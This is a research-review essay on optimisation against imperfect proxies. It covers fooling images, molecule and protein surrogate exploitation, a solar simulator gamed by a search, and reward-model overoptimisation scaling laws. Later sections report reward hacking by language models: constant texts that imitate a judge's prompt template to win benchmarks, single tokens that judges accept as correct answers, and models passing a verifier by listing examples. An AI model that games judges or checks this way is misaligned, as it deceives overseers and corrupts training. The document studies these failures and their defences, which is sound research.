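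On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, with no loss of accuracy on real photographs. This took 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the size of an ordinary class, and retraining without that imbalance didn't prevent fooling. The team suspects that CPPN patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. The new classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures into the extra class, so it had at least partly learned to recognise the encoding's style. That helps against the same search, but it is little evidence that the classifier would resist a search that produces images in another style.

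Later work tried to make the repair more general. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to give low confidence far from the training data, which greatly reduced overconfidence there without raising the error on ordinary images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that provably outweighs the others at great distances from the training data. Because pixel values are bounded, images can only get so far from that data, and the guarantee may not cover the fooling images that a search finds.

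### Newer classifiers and a simpler search

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the 2014 experiment on AlexNet and two newer designs, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It also tested a much simpler search, which starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps each change only if the confidence rises. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

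| Search and trials per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Direct encoding, 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Direct encoding, 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| One pixel at a time, 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The AlexNet figures for the shorter runs are close to those from 2014. With a longer run and a larger population, static fooled AlexNet almost completely, so it seems to have resisted static earlier because the search was too weak. The newest design, ViT-B/16, was the easiest to fool with static. The one-pixel search changed less than 4% of the pixels, leaving the images almost entirely black.

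Retraining with an extra class mostly failed in Gupta and colleagues' tests. It protected ResNet-50 against static, lowering median confidence from 79.5% to 2.6%, but the one-pixel search, with three times as many trials, still exceeded 97% on all three classifiers. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, whereas the 2014 team trained a new ImageNet classifier, so these results don't show that the 2014 method would fail on newer designs.

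Many current systems match images with text instead of choosing from a list of labels. CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they point in the same direction. The maximum score is 1, but real pairs typically score about 0.3, so an image could score much higher than a real match. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, used gradients to raise an image's lowest score across the titles of ten famous artworks. The resulting image scored 0.54 or 0.55 for every title, while the artworks scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own, so it would have ranked first in an image search for any of the ten.

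In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026), Gupta, Pandya and colleagues applied the one-pixel search to CLIP. Changing about 0.3% of the colour values in a white image gave an average score of 0.33 for ImageNet captions, compared with 0.27 for real photographs. With a medical version of CLIP, nearly blank images scored higher against radiology reports than the patients' own scans did. The result was less clear for DINOv3, which learns from images alone, because the nearly blank images had a higher median score than photographs but a lower average.

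The team also blended these images gradually into real photographs of the same class. The score often dropped sharply before recovering, which suggests that the evolved images lie in high-scoring regions separate from those of natural images.

### Detectors and missing images

Greyscale conversion can expose some optimised images. *FoCLIP* (2025) describes images altered to score higher on CLIP while still looking good. Removing the colour cut their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals, and a detector based on this difference was up to 91% accurate.

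A detector that looks for unusual inputs may stop working once a search takes it into account. Borji tested such detectors on photographs he had altered. Two that relied on the classifier's outputs flagged none of the photographs. Another, which measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of the training data, flagged all of them on one network and about half on a vision transformer. When he added a small penalty for that distance to the search, the detector flagged none, and the classifier's labels stayed the same.

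Models that answer questions about images can be confident even without an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about pictures they had not supplied. On average, the models described details of the missing picture without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Finding these failures required no search. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces them to training data in which the image is never missing, so training doesn't determine what a model should do without one. Classifiers have a similar gap, since every picture in their ordinary training belongs to a class.

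This also casts doubt on benchmark scores as a proxy for visual understanding. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. They then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The test questions were new, but they contained the same kinds of textual cues as the training questions, so a high score was no evidence that a model could read an X-ray.

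## Molecules, proteins and solar structures designed against a predictor or a simulator

Nobody can tell by looking at a new molecule whether it will work as a drug, the way anyone can see that an evolved pattern isn't a starfish. Chemists have to make and test it. They can't do that for the thousands of candidates that a search tries, so they score most of them with a surrogate model or with a simulator, which computes the result from physical rules.

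Simulators can be slow too. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) explain in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* that simulation is generally accurate but can take a lot of computation, so molecule designers often use surrogate models. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare evaluation times in several fields. A computer can check a new method of multiplying matrices in under a millisecond, but one detailed simulation of a large computer network takes 11 to 27 hours. Even an early estimate of a real battery's lifespan takes about four days of testing.

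A surrogate model is usually accurate for candidates similar to its training data, but a basic search isn't restricted to those candidates. The search moves towards high predictions, and some of the highest are for candidates in regions with no measurements to correct the model. This is another case of extremal Goodhart, and it is much harder to notice here than in images.

### A second predictor as a control

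In 2019 Renz and colleagues proposed a way to detect the problem in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe the experiment in detail and repeated it. It used laboratory results for three proteins that drugs act on, called EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2. Each dataset had between 667 and 842 molecules, of which only 40 to 140 were active. For each protein, the procedure was as follows:

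1. Renz's team split the molecules at random into two halves with the same share of active ones.
2. They trained a predictor on the first half, and its score guided the search.
3. They trained a second predictor on the same half with a different random seed (the model control), and a third on the other half (the data control).
4. They recorded all three scores during the search but never used the controls to select molecules.

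Each predictor was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that classified the molecule as active. A feature that really makes a molecule active should raise all three scores. If only the first score rises, the search may be exploiting a quirk of that predictor. A gap between the first score and the model control suggests that the quirk came from the random seed, while a gap only with the data control suggests that it came from the choice of training molecules.

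Renz's team tried three search methods, including a genetic algorithm. The optimised score kept growing, while the control scores ended up much lower and sometimes fell. The team recommended stopping a search when the control scores stop rising. Molecules used to train the data control can't also be used to train the predictor that guides the search, which is a drawback when the dataset is small.

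Langevin and colleagues objected that nobody had checked whether the three predictors agreed to begin with. They set aside a tenth of the molecules, added close chemical variants to enlarge the sample, and scored them all. For EGFR, even the molecules with the highest scores from the first predictor, 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the data control. A search could therefore produce a large gap between the predictors' scores just by finding more ordinary molecules like these.

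They then estimated the control scores to expect during the search. For each molecule the search produced, they drew control scores from held-out molecules with a similar optimised score, which gave a range that should contain 95% of the results. The control scores in the repeated experiment did not fall below that range. Much of the gap may therefore have been a form of the optimizer's curse, in which molecules selected for a high value of one noisy score tend to score lower on a second.

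In another test, Langevin and colleagues made sure the predictors agreed before the search began. For a new protein, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For JAK2, they kept the same data but made the forests less likely to fit individual molecules. The large gap did not appear in either case. But they also started these searches from held-out molecules of the same kind as the training data, while Renz's team had started from a random sample of a large chemical database. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of better predictors from the benefit of better starting molecules.

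Langevin and colleagues accept that searches may still exploit predictors. Agreement between the predictors also did not guarantee sensible molecules. One search method produced structures with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, which are nothing like usable drugs. All three predictors used the same design and the same description of a molecule, so a control predictor could not reveal any error it shared with the predictor being optimized.

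### What happens to accuracy during a search

*Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the loss of accuracy directly. For each of five proteins, it trained surrogates on the docking scores of 1,500 molecules. A docking score is a calculated estimate of how well a molecule fits into a protein. The correlation between predicted and actual docking scores was 0.76 to 0.88 on ordinary test molecules, but 0.22 to 0.38 on molecules generated to score well.

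Some of this drop would occur even if the surrogate's errors stayed the same size, because correlations tend to be lower among candidates with similar scores. The surrogates were still useful. For one of the proteins, 46% of the generated molecules passed the thresholds for docking, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, compared with 4% of randomly chosen molecules. For the hardest protein, the figures were about 6% and 1%.

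A docking score is a proxy for how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* warns that a generator may add long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein, which raises the score but makes the molecule harder to produce and less able to pass through membranes. According to *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, such flaws in the score do less harm when chemists use it only to rank finished molecules than when it guides the generator.

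One remedy is to keep the search near the training data. Chemists call the region where a predictor is reliable its *applicability domain*. Yoshizawa and colleagues count a molecule as inside this domain if its similarity to at least one training molecule exceeds a threshold. They searched for EGFR inhibitors, a type of cancer drug, using predictors of activity, metabolic stability and membrane permeability. Without a similarity threshold, the predicted properties improved, but the molecules drifted far from known inhibitors. They then gave zero reward to any molecule outside the domain of at least one predictor. These searches produced molecules with a structure typical of known inhibitors, including an approved drug.

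Strict thresholds can leave no molecule that satisfies all three predictors, so Yoshizawa and colleagues repeat the design process with different thresholds to find a workable combination, which in their example was 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43. The restriction also excludes good molecules that are unlike anything in the data. *PairIT* (2026) instead penalises departures from a starting molecule. Without the penalty, its generator settled on molecules that had almost nothing in common with the starting molecule and to which the property predictor gave misleadingly good scores.

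### Proteins far from the training data

Laboratory tests can show how far from its training data a protein predictor remains useful. *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* (Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues, 2023) studied GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. The team trained neural networks on variants with one or two mutations, then searched for variants with 5 to 50 mutations that the networks scored highly. When they tested these designs in yeast, many with 5 or 10 mutations worked, but success fell sharply beyond that. The most distant design that still bound to antibodies had 20 mutations, and it bound much more weakly than the natural protein.

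The team also trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting values. Their predictions were very similar for variants with up to two mutations but increasingly diverged beyond that, and some were implausibly extreme. Few of the ten-mutation designs from single networks of this type bound strongly. Designs chosen by the median prediction of all 100 did about as well as those from simpler, more successful networks.

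A predictor's accuracy on existing data was a poor guide to how well it would design proteins. Fahlberg and colleagues found that the more complex networks, which were good at predicting variants with four mutations, tended to do worse than simpler ones at designing variants with 5, 10 or 20. Some designs with as many as 50 mutations still seemed to fold properly but had lost the ability to bind to antibodies, which the search was meant to improve.

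Liu and colleagues trained a surrogate on variants of green fluorescent protein (GFP), which glows under blue or ultraviolet light. The variants were close to the natural protein, and the surrogate was kept fixed while a search selected for high predictions. As the selected variants moved away from the training data, the surrogate's score rose to about 5.6, while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. This is overoptimisation, but the paper gives no units and few details of the search, so we can't tell from this example how quickly such a failure sets in.

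Predictors of fluorescence don't always fail this badly. In *Lighting up protein design*, a neural network designed working variants of fluorescent proteins, although some that it predicted would glow did not. Many protein designers also take precautions. *Multi-Objective Protein Optimization via Modular Diffusion Steering* (2026) lowers the predicted score of variants that have too many mutations, and *RosettaSearch* (2026) rescores its final designs with a structure predictor that the search did not use.

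### Updating the evaluator during the search

Janus, the system that Liu and colleagues built, updates its surrogates as the search moves into new territory. It searches for programs, such as one that sets the charging current of a battery, and a language model writes both these programs and the surrogates that score them. The process has four main parts:

1. The language model modifies programs that have done well, and a group of surrogates scores the new versions.
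2. Janus selects some of them for the expensive real evaluation. It favours high predictions but also gives credit to programs that are unusual or whose scores are uncertain.
3. A program joins the population only if it passes the real evaluation, and from then on only its real score counts.
4. Janus adjusts the surrogates to fit the new results, and the language model writes further surrogates. Those that were good at picking out the best programs get more influence, especially over similar programs.

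Janus also occasionally evaluates a program without ranking it first, in case all the surrogates share an error.

The team tested Janus on five engineering and planning tasks, none involving proteins, and compared it with a version that evolved programs without surrogates. On average, Janus needed 59% fewer real evaluations to reach 99% of that version's final improvement. The reduction ranged from 17% for a device that separates two wavelengths of light to 83% for managing perishable stock. Each method was run only three times per task, so the individual figures are rough.

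The surrogates also became better at ranking programs they had not seen. On a task about managing queues in computer networks, a measure of how well they identified the top three of 40 later programs rose from 0 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. When Liu and colleagues stopped Janus from evolving new surrogates, its final improvement on the wavelength task dropped from 656% to 430%. But the method depends on a capable language model. With a weaker one, Janus was behind the simpler version on average over a battery-charging run, though it finished ahead.

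These tests measure how efficiently Janus searches, and they don't show that it would have prevented the GFP failure. Janus's main protection is the third step, because a program that exploits a surrogate wastes a real evaluation but can't join the population. In all five tasks, however, the "real" evaluator was a simulator, so a program that exploited the simulator would still have joined the population.

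### Solar structures that could not exist

Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) encountered such exploits in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*. They wanted arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy than a flat panel on the same area of roof. At 7 a.m. on the longest day of the year in Boston, a flat panel catches only about a third of the available direct sunlight. A 2012 study had found that three-dimensional structures, such as an open cube, could do much better.

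Brenner's team started from that study's simulator. A design is a list of triangular panels. For every six minutes of daylight, the simulator traces rays from points on each panel towards the sun and checks whether other panels block them. It then adds up the absorbed energy, including energy from light that bounces once from one panel to another. The search used a language model to rewrite the code that generates the panels, and kept building on promising versions.

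The first designs scored about four times as high as a flat panel, but they had tiers of panels floating in mid-air. Light could pass beneath the tiers and reach other panels. The simulator had no rule that panels need support, so it did not lower these designs' scores.

After the team fixed this, the search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The gaps between them were so small that the simulator did not detect that one panel blocked another and counted the same sunlight several times. Other designs had panels outside the permitted volume, where they avoided the shadows.

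The team dealt with these exploits in a repeated cycle:

1. The search proposes designs.
2. The simulator scores them.
3. A coding agent, Google's Antigravity, and a human expert inspect the results for designs that break the laws of physics.
4. The agent changes the simulator or adds a constraint.
5. The search starts again.

The constraint against floating tiers heavily penalises any design with a panel that neither touches the ground nor connects to it through a chain of panels with shared corners. The team also penalised overlapping panels and gave a score of zero to any design outside the permitted volume.

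The table shows the results after these repairs, with the area and daily energy of a flat panel set to 1.

| Design | Panel area or limit | Energy in one day |
|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1.00 |
| "High table", open to north and south | 3 | 1.99 |
| Open cube from 2012 | 5 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity with a central fin | 5 | 2.30 |
| "Tilted waffle" | 20 | 2.29 |

The best valid design collected 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel, far less than the apparent fourfold gain. It collected only 2.9% more than the cube. The high table may be more useful, because it collected 89% of the cube's energy with 40% less panel area.

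Brenner and colleagues suggest that the waffle did slightly worse than the cavity because its closely packed panels shade each other. But the cavity would also have met the waffle's looser area limit, so the search missed a better design. It could also have missed exploits, so the lack of obvious ones in the final round doesn't prove that the simulator has none.

The score also counts only direct sunlight on one day, 21 June, which the team chose for illustration. Some of the waffle's panels tilt 19 degrees to the south, which matches the position of the noon sun in Boston on that date. A design for a real roof would need a score for the whole year.

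### Errors in a predictor and gaps in a simulator's rules

When a surrogate overrates a molecule, its prediction is wrong. The solar simulator could trace light around floating panels correctly, but its rules should not have allowed them. Its rules about shadows were sound, but the calculation broke down for very small slivers.

New measurements can correct a surrogate, and a second surrogate trained on other data may reveal its errors. Neither would have helped with the floating tiers, which would have scored the same in another copy of the simulator. Someone had to notice that they were impossible and write a rule against them. Such a rule works for any design the search tries next, whereas a corrected surrogate may fail again on designs a little further from its data.

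Both faults appeared in a project to design new crystals. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a generator for materials that were both stable and new. The score compared each crystal's energy, as estimated by a learned model, with the energies of known competing materials. The generator first moved towards lithium–oxygen compounds for which the model predicted unrealistically low energies. The error was mainly in the predictor, and the team removed the incentive to exploit it by capping the reward for low energy.

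In a later version, the generator rearranged the atoms of single elements, such as magnesium, into different crystal structures. A standard benchmark counted these as new because no reference crystal had the same arrangement, although rearranging a metal's atoms does not make a new compound. They made up more than half of the crystals that the benchmark counted as new and sufficiently stable. After the team penalised all single-element crystals, their share fell to 0.4%.

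Prakash and colleagues then checked some of the results with quantum-mechanical calculations that were not used in the reward. These confirmed 63 of 67 stability claims for crystals with enough known competitors. For another 21 crystals with few known competitors, the calculations agreed well with the learned model's energies but could not show whether the crystals were stable, which would require calculating the energies of the missing competitors.

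## Language models optimised against reward models and AI judges

People have to judge whether a language model's answer is helpful, because no calculation can settle it in the way that a quantum-mechanical calculation can test a prediction about a crystal. Human judges are too slow and expensive to assess every answer a model gives during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model on them to predict how people would judge other answers.

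### How a reward model learns preferences

Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and repeat this thousands of times. They then take a language model, change it to output a single number r for each answer, and fit it to the choices with the formula

chance that people prefer answer a to answer b = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Training adjusts the scores to maximise the probability of the recorded choices. An answer that scores 2 points higher than another should beat it in about 88% of comparisons. A search, usually best-of-n or reinforcement learning, can then use the score as its proxy.

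Dharna and colleagues describe an early case in which a team at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The GPT model steered every story it continued towards a wedding party. Paul Christiano, whose team trained the model, suggested that the reward model predicted sentiment only weakly and was more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

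### The overoptimisation curves

To find the point where the target starts to fall, researchers have to measure the target throughout the search, which would require a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this by replacing the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score was the target by definition. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

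They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-n, this depends only on n, and a short argument gives the formula mentioned earlier. Rank all the answers the original model might give by their proxy score, and let u be the share that score lower than a given answer. For one random answer, every u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Picking the best of n makes an answer at rank u more likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers picked:

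KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The second step holds because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n answers. With n = 60,000, the divergence is 11.0 − 1.0 = 10.0 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. OpenAI explains the formula intuitively by saying that best-of-n is a bit like sampling only from the top 1/n of answers, which would give a divergence of exactly ln n. Because of the logarithm, each further nat takes nearly three times as many answers, so best-of-n suits only small amounts of optimisation.

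Gao's team found that two short formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here R is the average gain in gold score over the original model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. α describes how fast the gold score rises, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both constants depend on the search method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more gently. Its formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where the slope would be infinite.

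The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants as reflecting two kinds of Goodhart failure. In regressional failure, ordinary noise in the proxy makes the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score, which affects α. This noise alone would never make the gold score fall, as with the normal error in the earlier worked example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and so most of β, to extremal failure, in which the answers become unlike those the reward model was trained on.

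Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and β shrank smoothly as they grew. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so almost all the benefit came from the smaller β. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Four times as much new data helped a lot, but repeating the same data four times made no difference to the gold score. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

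These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and scores on single prompts are far less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado full of debris, and had a higher proxy score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34). The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored higher than "A sponge" on both measures.

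Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same gain, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty was in effect a way of stopping early. Gao's team warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The main limitation is the gold model. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the labels it learned from, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. The labels can be wrong, for instance, when an answer only looks right to the person rating it.

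### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Some methods train the language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too. With GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score, the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

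Gao's team had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the original model can never exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of known answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason for the second term is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The search can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM answers, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows.

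They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score reached by best-of-n closely followed √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well. The returns are small under either fit, since 500 times as much data raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

Based on this formula, Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with the logarithm of M, which for best-of-n means that n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Optimising less than this loses some of the possible gain, and optimising more risks overoptimisation. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a language model.

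When comparing reward models, a higher proxy score is weak evidence of better answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested three reward models using best-of-n sampling with n up to 405. The standard reward model scored its chosen answers higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model scored the standard model's choices lowest.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test can also be a misleading guide to how well it works in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared direct judges of creative writing, which immediately name the better of two stories, with reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning first. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit stories and the votes they had received, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.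 On a fixed test, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often than the direct judges did at every size. But when used to train language models, the direct judges gave better results in seven of eight matched settings.

When the judge and the writer each had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained against the direct judge peaked at 961 Elo, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons by the gold model. The writer trained against the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501. By then, even the writer trained against a reasoning judge with no special training was slightly better, at 542. Larger judges helped a good deal, including judges larger than the writer. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the difference. A smaller follow-up with another gold model was inconclusive.

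### Constant answers that win comparisons

Several public benchmarks rank language models with AI judges because human votes take weeks to collect. AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, has 805 instructions. For each one, a GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answer with a reference model's answer and picks the better one.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested "null models" on AlpacaEval. These models ignore the instruction and always return the same text, which a human judge would never prefer. The team first tried self-praise and requests to be chosen, which won less than 1% of the time. They then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt template, so that the judge misidentified the instruction and the answers. This text won 76.8% of comparisons after AlpacaEval's usual correction for answer length.

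Next they added a meaningless string to the front of the text and improved the string by random search, changing a few pieces at a time and keeping the version that the judge favoured most. The search used instructions from another public dataset, so the team didn't need to see the benchmark's instructions. The table compares the results with the best verified entries at the time.

| Benchmark | Best verified model | Imitated form only | With searched string |
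|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The search mattered even more with a weaker judge. When Llama-3-8B was the judge on AlpacaEval, the imitated form won only 2.9% of comparisons, probably because the small model was worse at following the instructions hidden in it. Using a string found by searching against that judge raised the win rate to 95.4%.

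Zheng and colleagues tried two defences, and neither worked. First, they kept the judge's real template secret and published only reworded versions. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, texts optimised on the reworded versions still won 92.1% of comparisons under the real template. Second, they used a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every answer from the reference model, and the text imitating the template also passed.

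Comparison worked better in Rainbow Teaming, the MAP-Elites search for harmful prompts mentioned earlier. The search at first scored each prompt by a reward model's estimate of the probability that the prompt had drawn an unsafe response from a language model. Mutation produced prompts so strange that the reward model began to misclassify safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled up with prompts that didn't work. The team then switched to a judge that compares responses, which was harder to exploit.

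Dharna and colleagues don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that strange text can push an absolute score up without limit, while in a comparison some of the judge's errors affect both sides and cancel out. This protection fails when a text can change how the judge reads the whole comparison, as the null models did.

In another case from the same collection, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began describing simple puzzles in comments as requiring advanced skills, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code, without the comments.

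### Punctuation marks that pass as correct answers

A model can learn to fool a judge even when the judge can see the right answer. In much of today's training on reasoning problems, the judge gets the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and only has to decide whether the response matches the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem by accident when the responses in one of their training runs suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct.

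They then tested ten such strings on a range of judges. The strings included a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. None of these strings answers a question, so every acceptance is an error. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them across five sets of questions, alongside those judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a test that uses ordinary responses.

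| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Strings accepted, average | Strings accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |

The worst case is the highest rate for any one string on any one set of questions. The accuracy column is almost no guide to it. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were about equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted the strings more than four times as often. Ordinary test responses are nearly all real attempts at an answer, so they don't show how a judge handles a lone colon.

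Zhao and colleagues had the judges reason step by step and take a majority vote over five tries, but this did not reliably help. It lowered the average acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better in mathematics. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the share of the strings that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question to assess an answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

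The most successful repair was adding training data. The team had a model answer 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the whole set. It accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and its accuracy on ordinary responses was 94.5%. None of the ten strings appeared in the added examples, so the judge had not just memorised a list. But many of the strings are openings much like those it trained on, and the test did not include a new search against the repaired judge.

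Some newer judges still accept answers with no content. In an audit reported in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to only 1.5% of 471 mathematics problems and rejected nearly everything else. Qwen3.6-35B, from the same year, accepted a single "{" on 84.7% of them.

### Rules that only list the examples

A program can replace the judge when answers can be checked exactly, but it checks only what it was written to check. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and has to find the rule behind the directions. The rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checking program applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if all the directions come out right.

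A model can pass this check by listing the trains that go east instead of finding a rule. Some answers gave the list openly, while others disguised it as a rule that named individual cars, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1", and so on.

To detect these answers, the team checked each one again on the same puzzle with all the trains and cars renamed. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They call an answer a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

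Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 gave four shortcuts, GPT-5 mini more than 80 at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5 nano 368. Nearly all the shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles. On the hardest quarter, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for only 3% of the puzzles but gave shortcuts for 74%. With the first check alone, it would have scored about 77%, well above the stronger GPT-5 at about 50%.

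Models that had not been trained with automatically checked rewards, such as GPT-4o and the Ministral models, gave no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues conclude that training with such rewards causes shortcuts. The comparison between models is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains its models, and two open models trained with such rewards, Olmo-3 7B and 32B, also gave no shortcuts. Olmo-3.1 32B provides stronger evidence, because it had a longer run of the same training as Olmo-3 32B and gave 13 shortcuts.

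The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model were trained on the puzzles, one rewarded by the first check and the other by the check with new names. For the first copy, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the rewarded score kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the second copy, the two scores stayed together throughout. The experiment covered only one kind of puzzle and one fairly small model, but it shows that the first, weaker check was enough to produce the shortcuts and that the check with new names prevented them.

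### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

A judge may have a dozen flaws, and training usually finds only one or two of them. Lyu's team asked whether an audit could identify the first one in advance. Their idea is that training can reinforce a trick only if the model sometimes tries it and the judge then accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get what they call the *exposure*:

exposure = (share of the model's responses that use the trick) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

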